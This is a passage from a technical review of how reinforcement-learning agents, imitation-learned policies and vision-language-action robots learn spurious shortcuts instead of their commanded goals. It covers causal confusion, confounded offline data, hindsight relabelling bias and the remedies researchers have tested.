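Their experiments show that agents exploit such resources without being rewarded for it. In a 13 × 13 grid, a simple learner with 16 weights per action and a visible shortest path collected more reward than one with 64 weights and no path. However, that path was provided to the agent, so it is not much like a memory. In another experiment, the agent left a fading trail of its own, which is a closer parallel. The trail also reduced the capacity the agent needed, but the effect was statistically significant at only one of the sizes they tried.

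One objection is that a person whose notes were switched no longer has the correct colour, while the maze agent still has it in its input and, as the swap test shows, doesn't respond to it. The agent's location also guarantees the signal only while nothing disturbs its routes. A learned goal should survive a change of circumstances, but a small push is enough to send this agent to the wrong exit.

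Both sides agree on the facts about the maze but disagree about whether the agent's location can count as part of how it stores its goal. Calling the location a memory is harmless if people only set the goal at the start and nothing gets in the agent's way. But that description is a poor guide for anyone who wants to redirect the agent halfway or predict what it will do after a collision.

### Other environments and attempted remedies

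The correlation doesn't require a colour signal. In a second environment, Key2Door, an agent collects a key near the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. It sees its location but not whether it has the key. In training it always starts on the left, so it always has the key by the time it nears the door and doesn't need to remember picking it up. In the test it starts near the door without the key, and it fails.

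A third environment, Diversion, requires no memory. The observation gives the agent's column and row, but the trained agent never leaves the top row and learns to ignore the row coordinate. It then fails when a diversion sign forces it into the bottom row. Suau and colleagues also describe, without an experiment, a grid with a visible clock. If the agent always starts in the same place and makes the same moves, the time determines its location, so a policy could choose every action by the clock.

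The tested remedies all widen the range of situations in the training data. DQN, an algorithm that trains on a store of past experience, did well in both the training and test versions of all three environments when the store held 100,000 experiences. When it held only the latest 10,000, performance on the ice fell because the store filled up with near-identical trips. Keeping 10% of actions random until the end of training prevented this drop.

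For PPO, replacing 20% of the agent's actions with random ones worked in the T-Maze and helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door, probably because random steps produce too few visits to the door without the key. In a later version of the same corridor, an agent that takes the best action 80% of the time lacks the key on only 0.3% of its visits to the cell beside the door.

Random actions can be dangerous on a real machine, and enough of them can change which policy is best. Broader training may have drawbacks even in simulation. Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026) find in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that training on additional states can improve generalisation to new settings but can also reduce accuracy.

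### The advantage function

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, studies a partial remedy that many algorithms already contain. Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, adjust the probability of each sampled action in proportion to a score. The score can be Q(s, a), the expected future reward after taking action a in state s. More often it is the advantage, which subtracts the average value V of being in that situation:

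A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

Here V sees only the representation Φ, so it averages Q over all state-action pairs that look alike under Φ, weighted by how often they occur. If the pair (s, a) makes up a share P of these, and Q̃ is the average over the others, then V = PQ + (1 − P)Q̃. Substituting this gives Suau's theorem:

A(s, a) = (1 − P)(Q(s, a) − Q̃)

The more common a pair is, the more the advantage shrinks its score. Suau works this out for the cell beside the door in Key2Door, for a representation that contains only location:

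| Chance of taking the best action | Visits with the key | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values of the same two moves stay at 1 and 0 throughout. A learner that uses them strongly reinforces going right on every visit with the key and makes no update on the rare visits without it, so it easily learns to go right whether or not it has the key. If it uses advantages instead, going right with the key no longer changes the policy much, while the rare mistake of going right without it changes the policy a lot.

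Suau points out an important limit of the theorem. Subtracting the average leaves the expected update unchanged, so it would make no difference with unlimited samples. The subtraction matters because real training batches are small, and every sample from the cell by the door may come from an agent with the key. The theorem also assumes that the estimates of Q come from the full state. If they come from a network that sees only Φ, the theorem no longer holds in this form.

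Suau trained agents with PPO and with REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, on the same three environments, with ten runs per experiment. Agents trained on advantages did well in both the ordinary and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. Larger batches helped the Q-value agents in Key2Door and Diversion but had little effect in the T-Maze.

This seems to contradict the earlier paper, where PPO failed despite using advantages. Suau attributes that failure to most versions of PPO rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which undoes the shrinking. Agents with rescaled advantages did fail the Key2Door test.

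The swap test results were consistent with the returns. In the T-Maze, agents trained on Q-values ignored the signal after the start, while agents trained on advantages responded to it throughout. But the agents trained on advantages also kept using a variety of routes, which by itself stops location from revealing the signal. The experiments therefore don't separate the benefit of the rescaled scores from that of the varied routes. Suau doesn't claim a guarantee or draw conclusions about more complex environments.

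### Causal confusion in imitation learning

These agents generated their own misleading data, but researchers had already found a similar problem in imitation learning, where the data comes from an expert. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates it with a car whose dashboard light comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict braking very well from the light, since a driver who was braking a moment ago is usually still braking. When the network drives the car, however, it brakes only if the light is already on, so it never starts braking.

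To test this, they trained pairs of policies on the same demonstrations with the same network design. One policy in each pair also saw the expert's previous action, which in the Atari games appeared as a small number on the screen. The extra information made the policies worse. The average score fell from 15.0 to −4.0 in Pong and from 80.9 to 24.8 in the driving game UpNDown. Yet the Pong policy that saw the previous action predicted the expert's moves better in demonstrations it hadn't trained on.

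The same pattern appears in results by Wang and colleagues for simulated driving. A policy that saw the car's past positions predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't, but it drove only a little over half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions. Prediction error on recorded data can't reveal this failure, because in the recordings the previous action is a good guide to the next one.

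To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained one network with random subsets of its input features masked, ran it in the environment with different masks, and kept the mask that earned the most reward. This raised the Pong score to 11.6. The method works on a compressed version of the screen. It recovered nearly all of the lost score, since a policy trained on compressed screens without the number scored 12.3.

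*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the causal diagnosis and attributes the problem to feedback. A policy's mistakes change what it sees next and take it further from the demonstrated states, which leads to more mistakes. A feature like the previous action makes this loop worse because it predicts the expert well but also feeds the policy's own errors back to it. The paper grants that the problem would be causal if the expert had reacted to something the learner can't see, and that unlimited data wouldn't help in that case.

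The experiments partly support this objection, since some of the policies that saw the previous action did catch up when they had many more demonstrations. The dispute matters more for choosing a remedy than for determining what a trained policy responds to, because swapping an input measures that whichever side is right.

Later work has found many variants. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) call them "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". In their own variant, a small module learns to correct a large robot model from an operator's interventions. They prove that if the module receives the model's proposed action, learning the correction is equivalent to learning the operator's whole action from scratch. This explains why the large model's skill is wasted, but it doesn't show that the module relies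 on a wrong cause.

It is less clear whether newer robot policies copy their past actions. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how well a small network could predict a policy's next action from its previous one. Older policies, trained to output a single best action, were more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, were much less predictable than the expert. This evidence is indirect because a policy's actions can be erratic for reasons unrelated to how it uses its history.

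Agarwal, Wei and colleagues trained nearly 200 diffusion policies for *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) and found that, with enough data and a suitable network, long histories did much less harm than earlier work had suggested. They note that nobody has yet rigorously established how far causal confusion applies to these policies.

Unlike the work above, *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) shows a policy relying on the past instead of its commanded goal. The policy flies a simulated drone using camera images, the drone's own motion, its last command and the next waypoint. It generates commands by flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, and was trained on about 5.5 million frames of expert flight. In a typical new frame, its command was within 0.02 m/s of the expert's, but it failed all 60 test missions.

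Lee explained the gap by replacing one input at a time with its value from another frame. Replacing the last command typically changed the new command by 0.85 m/s, while replacing the goal or the image changed it by only 0.01 m/s. The policy was repeating its last command, which is nearly always right in smooth expert flight. When Lee withheld the last command, the next policy copied the drone's measured velocity instead.

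Lee also tried DAgger, which, like the remedies for policy confounding, broadens the training data. It does this by having the expert label states the learner reaches. DAgger produced the first successes, in 38 of 180 missions, but on the expert's frames the policy still copied its last command and ignored the goal. Those frames may understate what the policy can do. In states from its own flights, replacing the image typically changed its command by 0.17 m/s, and in a tenth of them by more than 1.4 m/s. Lee did not report the same test for the goal.

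After two more rounds of DAgger, Lee trained a policy that received neither the last command nor the velocity as input. Replacing the goal now changed its command by 0.42 m/s. But its commands were much less accurate than before, and it completed only 24 of the 180 missions. Lee trained each version once, so some of the difference between 24 and 38 completed missions may be due to chance in training.

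## Hidden causes and hindsight labels in training data

A policy that identifies its goal correctly can still choose a bad way to reach it if its training data are misleading about the effects of actions. This can happen when the person or program that recorded the data had information the learner lacks, or when the training method selected or relabelled the data based on outcomes.

### The windy corridor

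The Windy Corridor task in *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* takes place on a 15 × 15 grid. The short route beside the lava takes about 13 steps, and the safe route takes about 39. At each step there is no wind with probability 0.6, and wind in each of four directions with probability 0.1. The wind affects the agent only when the agent moves forward, and at six cells on the short route a push toward the lava is fatal.

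The demonstrator sees the wind before acting and waits whenever moving forward would be fatal. It took the short route in 952 of 1,000 recorded episodes and reached the goal in all 1,000. The learner sees only its position, its heading and the goal. At one of the six exposed cells, therefore,

P(lava | s, forward) = 0, but P(lava | s, do(forward)) = 0.1

The first probability describes the moments when the demonstrator chose to move forward. The second describes an agent that moves forward whatever the wind.

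The researchers model this as a confounded goal-conditioned Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, apart from chance. Here a hidden variable U, the wind, influences both the demonstrator's action and the next state. When the learner takes over, U no longer influences the action but still influences the next state. The learner therefore can't use more recordings of the same kind to determine how likely each next state is when it chooses the action itself.

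The researchers tested several learning methods on these recordings, including contrastive RL. Contrastive RL trains a critic network to distinguish states that followed an action from unrelated states, and uses the critic's score to judge how well an action leads to a goal. The resulting policy took the short route and succeeded 51% of the time, close to the 53% (0.9⁶) expected from six cells with a 10% risk each.

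### Counterfactual transitions and the worst case

To reason about the missing cases, the researchers define a counterfactual transition, T(s, a, a′, s′). It is the probability that action a would have led to s′, among the moments when the demonstrator in fact chose a′. If a and a′ are the same action, the recordings give the answer directly. Averaging over what the demonstrator did gives the probability that the learner needs:

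P(s′ | s, do(a)) = Σ_a′ T(s, a, a′, s′) P(a′ | s)

At an exposed cell, the demonstrator moved forward 90% of the time and waited 10% of the time. Let x be the chance that moving forward would have been fatal when it waited. Then

P(lava | s, do(forward)) = 0 × 0.9 + x × 0.1

The recordings are compatible with any x from 0 to 1, so the risk lies between 0 and 0.1. The true risk here is the worst case, 0.1, because the demonstrator waited only when moving forward would have been fatal.

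Assuming the worst compatible transitions throughout gives an estimated chance of reaching the goal (strictly, a discounted measure of time spent there) that provably never exceeds the true one. The estimate can fall far below the true value, especially for actions the demonstrator seldom took. Only 48 episodes, or 5%, used the safe route, and for the rest the recordings put no limit on how badly a first step toward it might have gone. The working version avoids such underestimates by building in more knowledge. In Windy Corridor, it treats the effect of turning as known and keeps predicted states close to observed ones.

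This version, Causal Contrastive RL, learns a pessimistic model of the counterfactual transitions and trains the critic on imagined continuations instead of the recorded ones. It did better than standard contrastive RL in all three tasks, averaged over five training runs:

| Task | Hazard on the short route | Contrastive RL | Causal Contrastive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windy Corridor | Fatal wind, 10% per step at six cells | 51.3% | 91.9% |
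| PointMaze | Three swamp cells, each active 30% of the time | 34.7% | 100% |
| AntMaze | Two rockfall zones, each active in 40% of episodes | 62.9% | 81.5% |

In Windy Corridor, the new method took the safe route in every evaluation episode. But its transition model learned from additional data, so the comparison isn't quite even. In AntMaze, the additional data came from 300 episodes in which the researchers overrode the demonstrator's decision to wait and a rock hit the robot. Some of the improvement in AntMaze may therefore come from direct evidence of the danger. The proof also assumes the hidden variable changes independently at each step, whereas AntMaze sets its rockfalls once per episode.

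### Selecting for luck

Data can mislead a learner even if the demonstrator knew nothing extra. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen by a short route, through a door that is open half the time, or by a long route that always works. It can't see the door in advance, and out of habit it takes the short route on 900 of 1,000 trips:

| Route | Trips | Reached the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 900 | 450 |
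| Long | 100 | 100 |

Some methods learn P(a | s, g) from recorded trips, where g is the outcome the trip reached. In this example, the new policy imitates the 550 trips that ended in the kitchen, of which 450, or 82%, used the short route. It therefore takes the short route 82% of the time and reaches the kitchen on 59% of its trips, although the long route always leads there. Recording more trips made with the same habits would produce the same policy.

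Reaching the kitchen is a collider:

route → reached kitchen ← door

Across all trips, the choice of route is independent of whether the door is open. Among the trips that reached the kitchen, the door was open on every trip by the short route but on only half of those by the long route. If a learner uses only these trips, the short route seems never to fail.

*Causality of GCRL*, an early abstract, states that goal-conditioned methods can learn a biased policy by conditioning on a collider. The later version, *Causality in Goal Conditioned RL* (Malenica and Murphy, 2023), reports that these methods can learn poor policies when the data follow particular causal graphs. Malenica and Murphy are most concerned about healthcare, where unmeasured confounders are common.

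Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show in *You Can't Count on Luck* that a policy imitating the recorded actions that preceded an outcome reliably achieves that outcome if and only if selecting for it leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. Selecting trips that reached the kitchen fails this condition because it changes how often the door is open. Deterministic environments meet the condition because their transitions don't depend on chance, and Paster and colleagues note that most of the usual benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so.

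Their remedy is to group trajectories by what the agent did and label each group with its average result. In the kitchen example, the short trips would be labeled 50% and the long trips 100%, so conditioning on 100% would produce the long route. In a gambling task where a safe action always gives a reward of 1, a policy conditioned on a return of 1 in the usual way averaged −0.02, because it also imitated lucky gambles. With group averages as labels, it achieved the full return of 1.

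### Relabelled goals

Hindsight relabelling introduces the same selection into training. A relabelled goal is a result of how the environment responded to an action, so it carries information about whether the agent was lucky, even though, like a commanded goal, it has no influence on that response.

Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, call this a survivorship bias. In their grid example, a robot can take a short path through a cell that has a 75% chance of stopping it for good. Relabelling can use a goal beyond that cell only if the robot got through. The size of the distortion follows from Bayes' rule, leaving out the original goal and the number of steps left, which their version includes:

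P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

If the robot has a 25% chance of crossing and never reaches g when stopped, then g is four times as likely after a successful crossing as before the attempt. Relabelling therefore treats the 25% chance of crossing as 100%. In the experiment, the robot learned to prefer the short path although the longer one had a higher expected reward. In another environment, a "freeze" action sends the robot to a random place and holds it there for the rest of the episode. Relabelling counts each jump as a success at reaching the place where it landed, and the robot learned to freeze every time.

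Schramm and colleagues correct this by giving each training example a weight that cancels the fraction. They also mix in goals drawn at random, because computing the weights would otherwise sometimes require division by zero. In theory, the bias disappears with enough data. In practice, the weights come from a learned estimate of which goals the robot will reach, and the researchers cap the weights, which reduces noise but brings back some bias. *Arrive and Survive* (2026) cites this work among the evidence that learning from observed futures can distort estimates of goal-reaching.

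Relabelling can also reward an agent for outcomes it did not cause. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Chuck, Feng et al., 2025) describes a robot that should push a block to a target but never touches the block. The block stays where it was, relabelling makes that place the goal, and the robot gets a high reward. The label is correct, since the robot should leave the block alone when it is already at the target. But real tasks rarely start with the block at the target, so a training set full of these cases teaches the robot little about pushing.

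Their filter keeps only trajectories in which the agent influenced the object. It uses a test that they call a null counterfactual, which asks whether the object would have moved differently if something else had been absent. Formally, object i interacts with object j in a transition if

P(s′_j | s) ≠ P(s′_j | s without i)

Nobody can observe the object's next state both with and without i, so a trained network predicts both. A large difference between the predictions counts as an interaction. The filter then checks for a chain of interactions from the agent's actions to the target object, such as from a motor command to the gripper and then to the block. Agents trained with this filtered relabelling needed as little as a quarter of the experience to learn the simulated tasks.

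The test does not distinguish deliberate pushes from accidental ones, and it does not remove the survivorship bias. If a robot hits a puck and the puck bounces into a corner by chance, the filter keeps the trajectory, and relabelling still treats the hit as a reliable way to get the puck there.

### Delusions in sequence models

A model that has learned from a better-informed expert can also draw false conclusions from its own behaviour. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a technical report on sequence models, which predict each event from the ones before it, illustrates this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box, but the recordings don't include this knowledge. A model trained on them correctly predicts that whichever box the expert opens will contain the prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it picks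 a box at random and then predicts, with certainty, that it will find the prize. It has treated its own choice as evidence, as if the expert had made it:

P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = 1, but P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 1/2

Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference*, give a version with five slot-machine arms. The best arm pays out with probability 3/4 and the others with probability 1/4. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each other arm 10% of the time. An imitator has to infer the best arm from the history. When the expert pulls an arm, the odds that it is the best arm, rather than any particular other one, rise by a factor of six. If the arm then fails to pay, those odds fall by a factor of three. An imitator that treats its own pulls as the expert's will therefore double its odds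 on an arm after pulling it and winning nothing.

*Shaking the foundations* shows three runs of such an imitator, only one of which found the best arm. In one of the other runs, it pulled arm 3 on 19 of 20 turns and won only five times, although arm 1 was the best. A version that treats its past actions as interventions updates only on the payouts, and all three of its runs ended up on the best arm.

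Conditioning on a desired outcome can cause the same delusion. In the recordings, the expert gets a prize from box 1 only when the prize is there. If someone gives the model the goal "get the prize from box 1", it infers that the prize is in box 1, even if that person doesn't know where the prize is.

Vuorio and colleagues expect the delusion to be worst when the expert's choices reveal much more about the hidden variable than the results do. The delusion disappears if the imitator can observe that variable. If it can't, DAgger can correct the delusion as long as an expert is available. For cases without an expert, Vuorio and colleagues propose training a second model on the imitator's own exploration to infer the hidden variable.

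### When online learning avoids confounding

Schulte and Poupart (2024) argue in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* that an agent learning from its own experience does not face the windy-corridor problem, because it has access to everything that influenced its choices. A learner that explored the corridor itself would move forward in all winds and discover the 10% risk.

Their condition is observation-equivalence, which means the policy that produced the data and the policy being learned act on the same observations. It holds when an agent reuses experience from earlier versions of itself. It can also hold for recordings of others, such as expert games of Go, where both players and learner see the whole board. It fails if the demonstrator saw more than the learner does. In one of their examples, an injury affects both a hockey player's decision to shoot and the chance of scoring.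 The player knows about the injury and can allow for it, but a coach who learns by watching may not.

Observation-equivalence doesn't protect a learner from selecting on outcomes. The robot in Schramm and colleagues' grid collected its own data and still underestimated the risk, because relabelling used information from after the action. According to Schulte and Poupart, an online learner can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what would have happened if it had shot instead of passing, but it needs a causal model if the question also includes the fact that the player failed to score. Learning online also doesn't prevent the correlations that an agent's own policy creates, as the T-Maze agents showed.

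### A hidden factor behind the state and the goal

The wind links an action to its result. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DSAP*, propose a hidden factor z that links the state to the goal instead. In their example, a robot learns to lift a cube and then has to lift a sphere, so that a change in the object's shape changes both the state and the goal. Their causal graph contains the path

s ← z → g → a

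next to the path s → s_ab → a, where s_ab is a condensed description of the state. They argue that the first path confounds the influence of the state on the action and makes policies fail on new goals.

Since z is hidden, they adjust for a stand-in. This is a learned graph, here called C, of which state variables and actions influence which variables at the next step. In their account C depends on the goal, and the network uses it to compute s_ab. They then apply the backdoor adjustment twice:

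P(s_ab | do(s)) = Σ_C P(s_ab | s, C) P(C)

P(a | do(s_ab)) = Σ_C P(a | s_ab, C) P(C)

The first formula follows from their graph. However, the path that it blocks, s ← z → g → C → s_ab, exists only because the method feeds C into s_ab. The second formula does not follow. Adjusting for C blocks s_ab ← C ← g → a, but it leaves open

s_ab ← s ← z → g → a

because C is not on that path. Holding the goal fixed would block it. The policy in DSAP does take the goal as an input, along with C and s_ab, but so does every goal-conditioned policy. In their graph, z influences the action only through the state and the goal, so it doesn't confound π(a | s, g) in the first place.

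Wang and colleagues set out to estimate P(a | do(s)), which also averages over goals, whereas a robot that has just received a goal needs the action for that goal. When a sphere never appeared in training, the problem is better described as a lack of overlap, which adjustment can't fix. They also prove that the data determine C uniquely, but to do so they assume that every state variable is observable, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden z that influences the state. They name another assumption, that the state divides into separate variables, as the method's main limitation.

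The method nevertheless performed well. It succeeded in 94.6% of trials when a sphere replaced the cube (the best of the other methods scored 90.1%), in 96.9% when a table to be wiped had more friction (against 81.6%), and in 89.9% when blocks to be stacked had new shapes and colours and an immovable block stood among them (against 86.9%). Success at lifting fell to 69.6% without the condensed state and to 77.4% with a deliberately wrong graph. These results are good evidence that the learned graph and the condensed state help, but weaker evidence that they help by removing confounding, because the network also filters out irrelevant variables, such as the position of the immovable block. Extra friction changes how the table behaves, and it isn't clear how it would have influenced both the state and the goal during training, as a confounder would.

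The tests for an earlier method, GRADER, are easier to interpret. In *Generalizing Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Variational Causal Reasoning*, Ding, Lin and colleagues (2022) also learn a graph of the environment's transitions, but they assume they have measured every common cause. Each of their "spuriousness" tests breaks one known correlation. In the stacking task, objects of the same shape always had the same colour in training, while the test goals combine shapes and colours at random. In the Unlock task, the key and door were always in the same row in training but can be anywhere in the test. In the Crash task, where the agent must cause a collision between a car and a pedestrian, their initial distance was constant in training but varies in the test.

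Ding and colleagues compared GRADER with a version whose graph connects every variable to every other, so that nothing stops its predictions from using an irrelevant feature. These are the average test scores:

| Task | GRADER, correlation intact | GRADER, correlation broken | Full graph, correlation intact | Full graph, correlation broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack | 95.6 | 97.6 | 92.9 | 86.0 |
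| Unlock | 64.2 | 61.4 | 63.8 | 18.3 |
| Crash | 91.5 | 84.3 | 69.8 | 52.6 |

The Unlock result is the most striking, because the two versions did equally well until the key and the door were in different rows. Learning the graph from random actions worked less well than learning it while practising the task. The version that used random actions scored only 13.8 on Unlock with the correlation intact, because random actions hardly ever open a door.

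Both versions plan by using a learned model to predict what each sequence of actions would do, then picking one that should reach the goal. The planner receives the correct goal in every test, so the drop from 63.8 to 18.3 probably comes from the model making wrong predictions when the key and the door are in different rows, rather than from the planner failing to use the goal.

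## Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that computes actions from camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove". The images are its state, and the instruction is its commanded goal. Engineers usually start with a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of images and text, and train it to reproduce the recorded actions of people operating robots. This is imitation learning, so these models are evidence about goal-conditioned policies in general, not just reinforcement learning. Training with rewards wouldn't automatically prevent the same failures, though, as the worker that turns left at red doors illustrates.

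### How a scene gives away the instruction

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace the problem to how people collect demonstrations. An operator usually repeats one task many times in a fixed scene. A cabinet in the picture then almost always comes with the instruction "open the cabinet", and a bottle with "pick up the bottle". The choice of task determines both the wording and what is on the table:

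instruction ← task → scene

Few scenes appear with more than one instruction, so the recordings lack overlap. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) points out that incidental differences, such as a shifted camera or a changed background, can also distinguish one task's recordings from another's.

*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) adds that each recording contains many images but only one instruction, and assumes that nearly every image identifies its instruction. Having many images per instruction doesn't imply this, because ten tasks could start from the same scene, but the assumption becomes more plausible once the arm is moving. An image of a gripper carrying a bowl toward the stove shows which task is under way, much as the T-maze agent's row showed which signal it had seen. In most frames, then, a policy gains little from reading the instruction, as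 the bound on mutual information implies.

### Policies trained without instructions

To find out how much the usual benchmarks depend on instructions, Lian and colleagues trained a vision-language-action model with every instruction hidden and compared it with the same network trained normally. They used two simulated benchmarks, RoboCasa, with 24 tabletop tasks, and LIBERO, with four suites of ten tasks each. These are the success rates:

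| Benchmark | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa | 44.6% | 47.8% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0% | 92.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8% | 97.4% |

LIBERO Goal is the exception because several tasks share the same scene. With a bowl, a stove and a drawer in view, the instruction might be to put the bowl on the stove or in the drawer. A policy that picked one of the ten tasks at random and carried it out perfectly would succeed 10% of the time, which is almost exactly what the image-only model achieved.

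High scores on the other three suites are therefore poor evidence that a robot follows instructions, since a policy can achieve them without being given any. But the comparison doesn't prove that the full model ignores its instructions, because a network trained on both images and instructions could reach the same score using either. On LIBERO Goal, the full model must have used the instruction to score 97.4%.

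Even on RoboCasa, where the two models' averages are close, they did better on different tasks. The image-only model was slightly better at putting objects into containers and closing them (54.0% against 50.3%), but much worse at moving objects off a plate (42.0% against 58.5%).

Lian and colleagues also trained both models on recordings from real robots. The image-only model fitted the recorded actions somewhat less well, with an average loss of 0.13, against 0.08 for the full model. In SimplerEnv, a simulator that looks quite different from the recordings, the image-only model almost never succeeded. Lian and colleagues call this the key evidence for a visual shortcut. However, the full model succeeded in 55.2% of trials there, which suggests that it had learned something other than the image-only policy. To find out what a trained model responds to, researchers have to test that model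 with a changed instruction or scene.

### Moved objects and changed requests

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested six vision-language-action models this way on five tasks from LIBERO Object. In each task, a robot arm must pick up a named grocery item, such as butter or orange juice, and put it in a basket. During training, the requested item for each task always stood in the same place. Zhang and colleagues recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm was heading even if it failed to grasp anything.

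Zhang and colleagues used two kinds of change from LIBERO-PRO, a set of altered LIBERO tasks. The first swaps the positions of the requested object and another object but keeps the instruction. If the arm goes to the requested object's old position, it could be following either the scene or a location it associates with the instruction, because both lead there. The second keeps the scene but requests a different object in it. The researchers chose cases where this object was not in its training position, so the arm had three possible destinations: the target location of the scene's original task, the newly requested object's position in training, and that object's current position.

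| Model | Trials per test | Object moved: closed at old place | Object moved: closed on object | Request changed: closed at scene's original place | Request changed: closed at requested object's training place | Request changed: closed on requested object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| TurboVLA | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| SmolVLA | 200 | 200 | 0 | 167 | 30 | 0 |
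| π0 | 200 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 197 | 0 |
| π0-FAST | 200 | 199 | 0 | 3 | 191 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 200 | 121 | 42 | 36 | 157 | 2 |

OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the same place regardless of the instruction, and SmolVLA usually did too. Zhang and colleagues call this a scene shortcut. The robot that turns left at red doors regardless of its goal fails in the same way.

The three π models behaved differently. When asked for a different object, they usually changed direction, but they went to where that object had stood in training. Zhang and colleagues call this an instruction shortcut. For example, a model asked for the butter moves the arm to where the butter used to be, even if something else is there now.

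These models have a large goal effect, because changing only the instruction changes what the arm does. But the arm may be going to the place where the named object stood in training, which is a proxy feature for the object. An engineer who tries two instructions in one scene and sees the arm go to two different places would still have to move the objects to tell whether the robot is pursuing them or their training locations.

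How far the object moves also matters. In a separate test by Zhang and colleagues on LIBERO Goal, π0-FAST reached 80% of targets moved less than 20 cm, but only 3% of those moved more than 30 cm. The researchers suggest that a policy can head for a familiar place and use its cameras to make small corrections on the way. A test that moves objects only slightly could therefore make a policy look much better at finding them than it is.

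### Two routes from the instruction to the action

One explanation for the instruction shortcut is that robot training has damaged the model's ability to find a named object in an image. Zhang and colleagues looked for this ability in the model's attention, which determines how much information each token (a piece of text or a patch of an image) takes from the others. In π0.5, the object's name drew on the patches showing the moved object 6.4 times as strongly as on an average patch. In the four other models measured, the figure was between 0.8 and 1.5.

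So π0.5 seems to locate the moved object, yet its arm usually goes somewhere else. The location might have no influence on the action, or something else might override it. To find out, Zhang and colleagues blocked parts of the network's attention. The instruction can reach the tokens that produce the movement by two routes:

instruction → action tokens

instruction → image tokens → action tokens

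They blocked each route in turn while leaving the images and the instruction unchanged. These are the results from 200 trials with moved objects:

| Route blocked | Closed on moved object | Closed at old place | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 29 | 119 | 15 |
| Through the image | 0 | 112 | 5 |
| Direct | 64 | 61 | 81 |
| Both | 4 | 86 | 8 |

The unblocked model's count is 29 here instead of about 42 because Zhang and colleagues used a stricter criterion. In two of the five tasks, the moved object stood where another task had trained the arm to go, so reaching it might have been luck. They excluded those reaches from this count, but the last column includes successes in all five tasks.

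Blocking the route through the image eliminated the reaches to moved objects, so the model had been using information from the image to make them. These reaches more than doubled when the direct route was blocked, so that route had been steering the arm away from the moved objects. In the original scenes, π0.5 still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials with the direct route blocked. The object is in its usual place in those scenes and both routes lead the arm to it, so ordinary tests don't reveal the conflict.

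Another experiment gives clearer evidence of what the direct route carries. The researchers gave the image tokens the original instruction, which asked for the orange juice, but sent a second object's instruction along the direct route. The gripper closed at the second object's training place in 16 of 50 trials, and never did so when the direct route carried the original instruction or nothing. In the same experiment with alphabet soup, however, sending a second instruction had the same effect as blocking the route.

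The two routes don't separate good and bad influences perfectly. With both blocked, no instruction reaches the action tokens, yet the arm still went to the old place in 86 of 200 trials, so π0.5 also follows the scene to some extent. The direct route also carries information from the image, because the instruction tokens take it in. The results don't carry over to π0, which never reached a moved object with either route blocked. All the tests used one robot arm in simulation.

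Part of π0.5's computation steers the robot toward the named object, and another part steers it toward the place where the object used to be, so there is no simple answer to whether the robot is pursuing the object.

### Changing the training

The most direct remedy is to record several tasks in every scene, which Lian and colleagues recommend for the long term. But new demonstrations are expensive, so researchers have also tried to make better use of existing ones.

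LangForce adds a term to the training objective that is meant to reward actions for depending on the instruction. With v for the image, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action, it is the log-likelihood ratio

log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v) = log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v)

The left side is large when the instruction makes an action much more likely than the image alone does. By Bayes' rule, it equals the right side, which measures how much the action helps predict the instruction once the image is known. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero for the recorded actions, so the formula can't create a dependence on the instruction that is absent from the data.

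The implementation also departs from the formula. Lian and colleagues add 64 tokens that summarise the input for the part of the network that generates actions. They run the model twice, once with these tokens before the instruction, so that they summarise only the image, and once with the tokens after the instruction. The new term rewards the image-only summary for making the instruction easier to predict. But a summary of an image can't contain information about the instruction that the image lacks, so this term doesn't measure what the action adds.

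The full method still helped. Success in SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5%. The extra tokens alone brought it to 57.5%, and running the model both ways without the new term brought it to 61.3%. On RoboCasa, success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. With a real arm and four kinds of vegetable, successes rose from 71 to 97 out of 120 trials. These results support the training procedure more than the mathematical explanation for it.

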